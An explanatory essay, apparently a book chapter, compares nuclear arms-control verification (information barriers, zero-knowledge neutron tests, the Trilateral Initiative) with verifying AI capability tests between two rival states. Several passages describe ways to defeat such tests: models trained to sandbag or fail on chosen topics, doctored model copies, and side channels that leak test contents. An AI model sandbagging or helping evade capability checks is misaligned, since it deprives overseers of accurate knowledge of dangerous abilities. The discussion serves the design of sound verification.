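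Human markers could work inside the guarded building and send out only the marks. But both states would have to trust them with whatever they read, and few people qualify. A sensible compromise would be for the AI marker to grade all 200 answers and for two cleared experts, one from each state, to check perhaps 20 of them. The experts would check mainly answers that the AI marker graded with low confidence, plus a few chosen at random. Most of the hazardous text would then be erased unread when the machine shut down.

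### What repeated results give away

Even a perfect machine has to release a result. A yes-or-no result contains at most one bit of information. On a test of 1,000 items, a total score contains at most about ten bits, and a list of which items the model got right contains up to 1,000. If B tested A's model every week for a year, it would learn at most 52 bits from yes-or-no results, or about 520 from total scores.

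B could learn more by choosing the questions cleverly. If it ran 199 questions and then the same 199 plus one more, the difference between the totals would show whether the model could answer the added question. B could do this with any question that interested its military.

A can learn about the test in a similar way. Suppose its model normally scores 540, and A submits a copy with most of the chemistry knowledge removed. If that copy scores 340, about 200 of the items the original got right depend on chemistry. A could also train a model to fail the whole test if it included a question on a particular topic. A could then infer from a score near zero that the topic was in the test, even though no question had left the machine. The approved list of functions would not prevent this, because the model would only be answering badly.

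Failures and delays can also reveal information. In Cankaya's design, B's computers could deliberately return a wrong result, making the machines disagree and release nothing. Each false alarm could send B one bit, so Cankaya wants the states to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating. The host of an enclave can see how long a test takes and how much electricity it uses. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data even from a protected chip.

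Several simple rules would reduce these leaks. The machine could report only whether the model had reached the trigger, do so at the same hour every time, and draw new test items at random for each run. The rules could limit A to submitting versions of the model whose fingerprints already appeared in its training records, which would make doctored copies harder to use. The states would also have to limit the number of tests per year, although a low limit would give A more time between tests to train past the trigger.

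## What arms control shows about checking secret objects

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. A state that has promised to dismantle a warhead has to convince its rival that the object in the container is a warhead, without revealing how it works. The rival needs proof because the state could hand over a fake and keep the real warhead.

The treaties between the United States and Russia mostly avoided this problem. According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the treaties limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could track by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. Inspectors can't count warheads in storage this way.

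The two countries probably have few big design secrets left to learn from each other. But the historian Wellerstein (2016), in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, notes that if a state knew exactly what was in a warhead, it might work out how many neutrons would disable it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits what inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons may learn.

*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review for British Pugwash, a group of scientists concerned with arms control, describes a 1967 American trial that showed how hard the problem was. Inspectors watched the dismantling of 72 objects, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. With the least access, they judged fewer than half correctly, which is worse than chance. With the most access, they got about 80% right. The organisers also tried 80 times to cheat in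 the checks on the recovered plutonium and uranium, and the inspectors caught at most three of these attempts.

Even the lowest level of inspector access revealed too much classified information. *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a 1969 government report's finding that "many items of classified weapon design information would be revealed" at that level. Inspectors would have learned these secrets without being able to tell which warheads were real.

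### The information barrier

Rivals have nevertheless accepted some measurements of hidden objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used neutron counts to check whether a closed canister held a permitted Soviet missile or a banned one. In 1989 Soviet scientists let an American team put a radiation detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. Anderson and colleagues report that the Americans recorded everything the detector picked up for about 20 minutes. The record showed uranium and plutonium but apparently no sensitive details of the design. Some people have since suggested that the object was not a warhead.

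More measurements would have made the Americans surer, but might also have revealed the design. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed, non-secret result. It works like a kitchen scale in a locked box with a single lamp that turns green if the bag on the scale holds more than 300 grams of flour. The baker wants to be sure that the box does not also record the recipe, and the customer wants to be sure that the lamp stays off for an empty bag.

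Arms-control specialists call the owner's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication". Doing both on the same device is difficult. Philippe, Barak and Glaser say in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that project teams usually expect the warhead's owner to supply the equipment. The owner can then certify it fairly easily, but the inspector has to authenticate a rival's device in the rival's building, perhaps with the rival's tools. The inspector is usually not allowed to examine the device again after it has measured a warhead, because it has handled secret data.

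A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop for nuclear-materials specialists, describes how an owner could hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip, in the electronics. Some Trojans respond to temperature or to the chip's age, so a device could pass every earlier check and cheat only during the inspection. The inspector could pick one of ten circuits at random and later take the others apart. That would deter the owner from swapping circuits in the workshop or in transit, but it would help less against a change made at the factory.

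Philippe and colleagues also suggest reversing the arrangement. The inspector supplies a device that can report only pass or fail, and the owner uses it once, in front of the inspector. The owner locks in the result with a commitment, keeps the device and takes it apart. The inspector receives the result only after the owner finds nothing suspicious inside.

### Attributes and templates

The states must also decide what the device should check. One option is attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The limits can be public, and nobody needs a second warhead for comparison. But Glaser and colleagues point out that the owner then knows exactly which fakes will pass. For example, a plain lump of plutonium above the minimum mass could pass.

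The other option is to compare the object with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that both states accept as real. This comparison is harder to fool, and it can distinguish one type of warhead from another. But the states first need a genuine reference warhead, and the stored measurement is secret. Anderson and colleagues describe a 1997 American study that proposed averaging the measurements of several declared warheads and storing the result under two locks, so that neither state could access it alone.

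A customer might check a loaf by its attributes, asking whether it weighs at least 800 grams and contains rye. The customer could also check it against a template, by buying a loaf from the shelf and comparing the two. The template check catches more tricks, provided the baker did not plant the loaf on the shelf.

### What the Trilateral Initiative built

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, worked on ways to check plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The participants first looked for a measurement that inspectors could study as closely as they liked without learning anything secret. They found none, so they turned to checking attributes behind an information barrier.

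They also settled for a modest claim. The agency would accept secret forms of weapons material without trying to establish that they came from a warhead. Proving that would have required trusted templates. For plutonium, the device had to answer three questions:

- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is it weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Does its mass exceed a minimum agreed for that site?

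*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the prototype. Technicians put the container into a large box, where one instrument identified the plutonium from its gamma rays and another helped work out its mass from its neutrons. The box showed a green light for "yes" and a red one for "no", and shut itself down if anyone opened it.

The working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from making such checks. Both governments called the project a success and left it to each state to sign an agreement with the agency. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, says that negotiations on those agreements never took place.

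Shea puts much of the blame on politics. In November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations supported the project less than their predecessors had. A separate US–Russian agreement on plutonium had already drawn attention away from the project.

Mayhew agrees that the governments lost interest, but lists practical questions that were still open. The partners had not settled how the IAEA could trust the equipment. If the agency supplied it, the United States or Russia might reject it without saying why, or refuse to give it back. The partners planned to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended first. They also had not agreed on a budget or on when the material would count as permanently out of weapons use.

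When the group said there was "no technical problem", it was therefore describing what engineers could do. No device yet existed that all three partners had accepted. American and Russian scientists continued without the IAEA, and by 2010 they had demonstrated the prototype to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. Mayhew concludes that scientists should not wait for a political opening to do this work, because the opening may close before they finish.

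### Britain and Norway

In 2007, Britain and Norway began trying to build equipment that a state with nuclear weapons and one without them could both trust. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a light, battery-powered information barrier made of standard electronic parts. It checked only whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above an agreed limit. The engineers wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to inspect. They tried the device on plutonium samples in Scotland in 2012 and tested an improved version on reference samples in 2014.

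They also practised inspections using two invented countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania. The first exercises, in 2008 and 2009, covered the dismantling of a single imaginary warhead, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. In the December 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a real British nuclear weapons site.

The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They did not hand over building plans or explain how the containers were made. The Norwegians therefore could not judge whether someone could defeat the seals or fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules reduced their time, and they left without clearly understanding how the site worked.

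The inspectors left confused even though these were allies acting out a treaty with no secret warhead at stake. A and B can expect more confusion unless they first agree on the procedure in detail. Britain and Norway drew much the same lesson and advised against improvised visits. They call their device a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in real inspections. There was also no dismantlement treaty under which to use it.

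Later work has been a little more hopeful. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) concluded in its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* that several countries together should be able to monitor the dismantling of a warhead, although hard problems remain. The US Department of Energy (2017) concluded more generally, from its research with Britain, that an effective system has to balance protecting information with providing enough of it.

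### A proof with marbles and neutrons

Glaser and colleagues proposed a method that never measures the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers had developed for digital claims, to physical objects. The 2014 workshop paper explains the method with marbles.

Suppose Alice has two cups with 37 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, Alice pours, and Bob counts 100 marbles in both. He would have counted 100 however many marbles each cup held, so he has learned only that the numbers match.

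If Alice has 37 marbles in one cup and 30 in the other, she can prepare buckets with 63 and 70 so that each matching pair totals 100. But Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, and half the time he will find 107 marbles in one bucket and 93 in the other. If they play five times, Alice has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

For warheads, radiation detectors take the place of the buckets. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid, and a fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the owner can load a detector in advance. A full inspection would go as follows:

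1. The states agree on a target, say 1,200 bubbles. This is the number a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. The owner measures similar warheads in private and loads each detector with the missing bubbles. Where a warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, the owner loads 500.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and the neutron energy, and the owner brings the matching sets of covered detectors, one for each object. One of the objects is the reference warhead.
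4. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
5. The owner exposes the objects to the neutrons, while both sides measure the strength of the source.
6. Both sides count the bubbles. If an object matches the reference, every detector shows about 1,200, and the picture is flat.
7. The inspector chooses some detectors for a further check. They no longer hold anything secret, so the inspector can make sure that they worked.

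The counts vary by chance, typically by about √1,200, or 35 bubbles. The owner also uses neutrons to load the detectors, so the total varies in the same way whatever the object looks like. An inspector could therefore produce an equally informative picture without a warhead.

Cheating is risky because the inspector chooses which detectors to use on which object only after the owner has prepared them. Philippe and colleagues calculate that an owner who hides one fake among 25 objects and prepares a matching set of detectors for it has a 96% chance of getting caught. The fake passes only if the inspector happens to pair it with those detectors, a 1 in 26 chance when the reference warhead is counted.

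### The 2016 experiment and its critics

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method at a laboratory in Princeton. The researchers used five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead and hid them under an aluminium hood. Seven detectors stood in a row behind the hood. The researchers measured each arrangement ten times, from one angle and with one neutron energy, and aimed for a total of 1,191 bubbles in each detector.

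With the correct arrangement, the counts varied no more than chance would explain. The researchers then tested four fakes, made by swapping the cubes from left to right, adding a steel cube, or taking one away. For each fake, a genuine object would have produced counts that uneven less than once in a trillion tries.

The fourth fake had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would have looked that uneven about 1.3% of the time. A rule that rejected anything below 5% would have caught this fake, but it would also reject one genuine object in 20. A 1% rule would have let the fake through. The researchers recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. The result is good evidence that the basic method works, but the objects were simple and contained no nuclear material.

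Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops parts of American nuclear weapons, had already reviewed the proposal. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they saw no way around needing a trusted reference warhead. Without one, the inspector would learn only that the objects were alike, and they could all be empty containers. The proposal's designers suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice. The inspectors would then have to keep track of it between inspections, because every inspection needs it.

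The Sandia team also worried about honest mistakes. A computer can repeat a mathematical proof thousands of times, but each warhead measurement might take tens of minutes to hours. If the objects are slightly out of line, their edges may appear in the picture. If the neutron source fails to start, the detectors show only what the owner loaded, a complete negative image of the warhead. Mixing the counts from all the detectors would remove the picture, but the reviewers were not sure the mixed counts would be safe either.

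They thought more highly of letting the inspector choose at the last minute. This makes cheating harder with any kind of detector, even when the inspector cannot fully examine the equipment.

Kemp and colleagues proposed a second physical method in 2016. According to FAS, it would examine an object's shape and materials at the same time and protect the result with a physical version of a cryptographic hash, without relying on electronics or software. They expect measurements to be quick, but FAS cautions that the politics of disarmament are separate from the technology.

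### Nevada and Semipalatinsk, 1988

Technical work has sometimes moved an agreement forward. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The United States delayed ratifying it, partly because it doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The same explosion causes a stronger tremor in some kinds of rock than in others.

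In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The first explosion was in Nevada in August, and the second was at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The visiting scientists put a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists used the wave's speed to calculate how powerful the explosion was. They could then compare this figure with seismometer readings.

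The two countries shared access to their test sites, details of the local rock and data on earlier explosions, but kept the design of the bombs secret. The cable could pick up electrical signals from the device, so the equipment had to keep those signals out of the recording. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules, which included measurements at the test site for larger explosions, and the treaty came into force that December.

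Checking a treaty limit on underground nuclear tests was easier than checking a warhead, because a rival could measure the shock in the rock while the owner kept the bomb's design secret. A cap on the computing power used to train a model has some of the same advantage, but a limit on what the model can do does not.

### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification system, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme immediately after signing. According to Wellerstein, when researchers later asked former Soviet biologists why, some said intelligence officers had told them the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without checks would otherwise be pointless.

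In the 1990s the member states negotiated a protocol to add checks. States would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and an international body would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would do little to expose a determined violator, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. It also said the visits could reveal secrets of its biodefence programme and of American drug and biotechnology companies.

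Supporters replied that the draft let the host limit what visitors saw, and that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. Some independent specialists agreed with the United States that the draft was weak but wanted negotiators to fix it. But the United States opposed the whole approach, and the negotiations collapsed.

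The American objection had some force. If inspectors learn a company's methods but cannot tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, the burden falls mostly on honest states. A could make much the same objection to an AI test if it had to open its model to examiners who might still miss a hidden ability.

### How AI models differ from warheads

An AI check has to keep the test secret as well as the object, while a warhead check only has to protect the object. Engineers can publish the design of a warhead detector because even years of studying it would not help the owner make lead behave like plutonium. A and B would also have trouble using the single-use device that the inspector supplies and the owner keeps, because A could take it apart after a weapons test and find B's questions inside.

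Fingerprints make it far easier to match one model to another than to match warheads, and they leave no 1.3% result to dispute. But a match doesn't show what the model can do. There is no reference object for the ability to help build a weapon. The states could keep an older model that had the ability, but a new one might have it too and work quite differently inside, so comparing the two might not reveal it.

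A capability test is therefore more like an attribute check, but it has a weakness that the plutonium check did not. A state handing in material from its warheads wants a green light, and it needs real plutonium to get one. Under a halt agreement, A wants the test to find nothing, and sandbagging can produce that result even if the capability is there.

Cheating also carries different risks in the two cases. In the neutron test, an owner who presents a fake may reveal part of a real design when the picture comes out uneven, which Philippe and colleagues count as a deterrent. A developer who hides a model's ability reveals nothing by doing so, and may even protect its secrets better.

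Finally, a developer can copy a model or alter it after the test. A state that dismantles a warhead has one fewer, and it can't copy the plutonium to make another. The Trilateral Initiative's working group could plan its sampling around the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock, because it thought a smaller loss was unlikely to matter strategically. For A and B, a single hidden copy of a dangerous model could matter as much as the declared one.

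### Baker's more hopeful reading

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) thinks good preparation could reduce the main difficulties to a level that states have managed before. One of Baker's example rules, which is close to the agreement between A and B, is to stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level on an objective benchmark.

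Baker compared the strongest verification systems for nuclear agreements that aimed to prevent the spread of weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. None of these systems had a known major failure, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. States have also accepted a great deal of exposure, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

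Weaker systems did worse, such as the IAEA's older inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite these inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. A and B might not get the chance to strengthen theirs after a failure, because one of them could already be using a model it had trained in secret.

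Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing private data, and on states starting with a limited system that they can quickly expand. Baker also concedes that governments are probably less willing to pay for checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, at least until they take the danger more seriously.

Nuclear arms control is a better precedent for some AI checks than for others. The successful systems tracked missiles, nuclear materials and explosions, which inspectors or sensors could find and measure. Chips and data centres are fairly similar to these, and Baker's proposal relies on mechanisms built into the chips. Such mechanisms might show that A ran the agreed test on the agreed model, but they would not show whether the questions were good or the model performed as well as it could.

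A and B could still start with less important systems, as the nuclear powers did. The Americans and Soviets inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more. A and B could begin with an old model and test questions they were ready to retire, and let each side's engineers try to rig the testing machine or make it leak secrets. They would then know which equipment both could accept before either had to put its best model in the machine.
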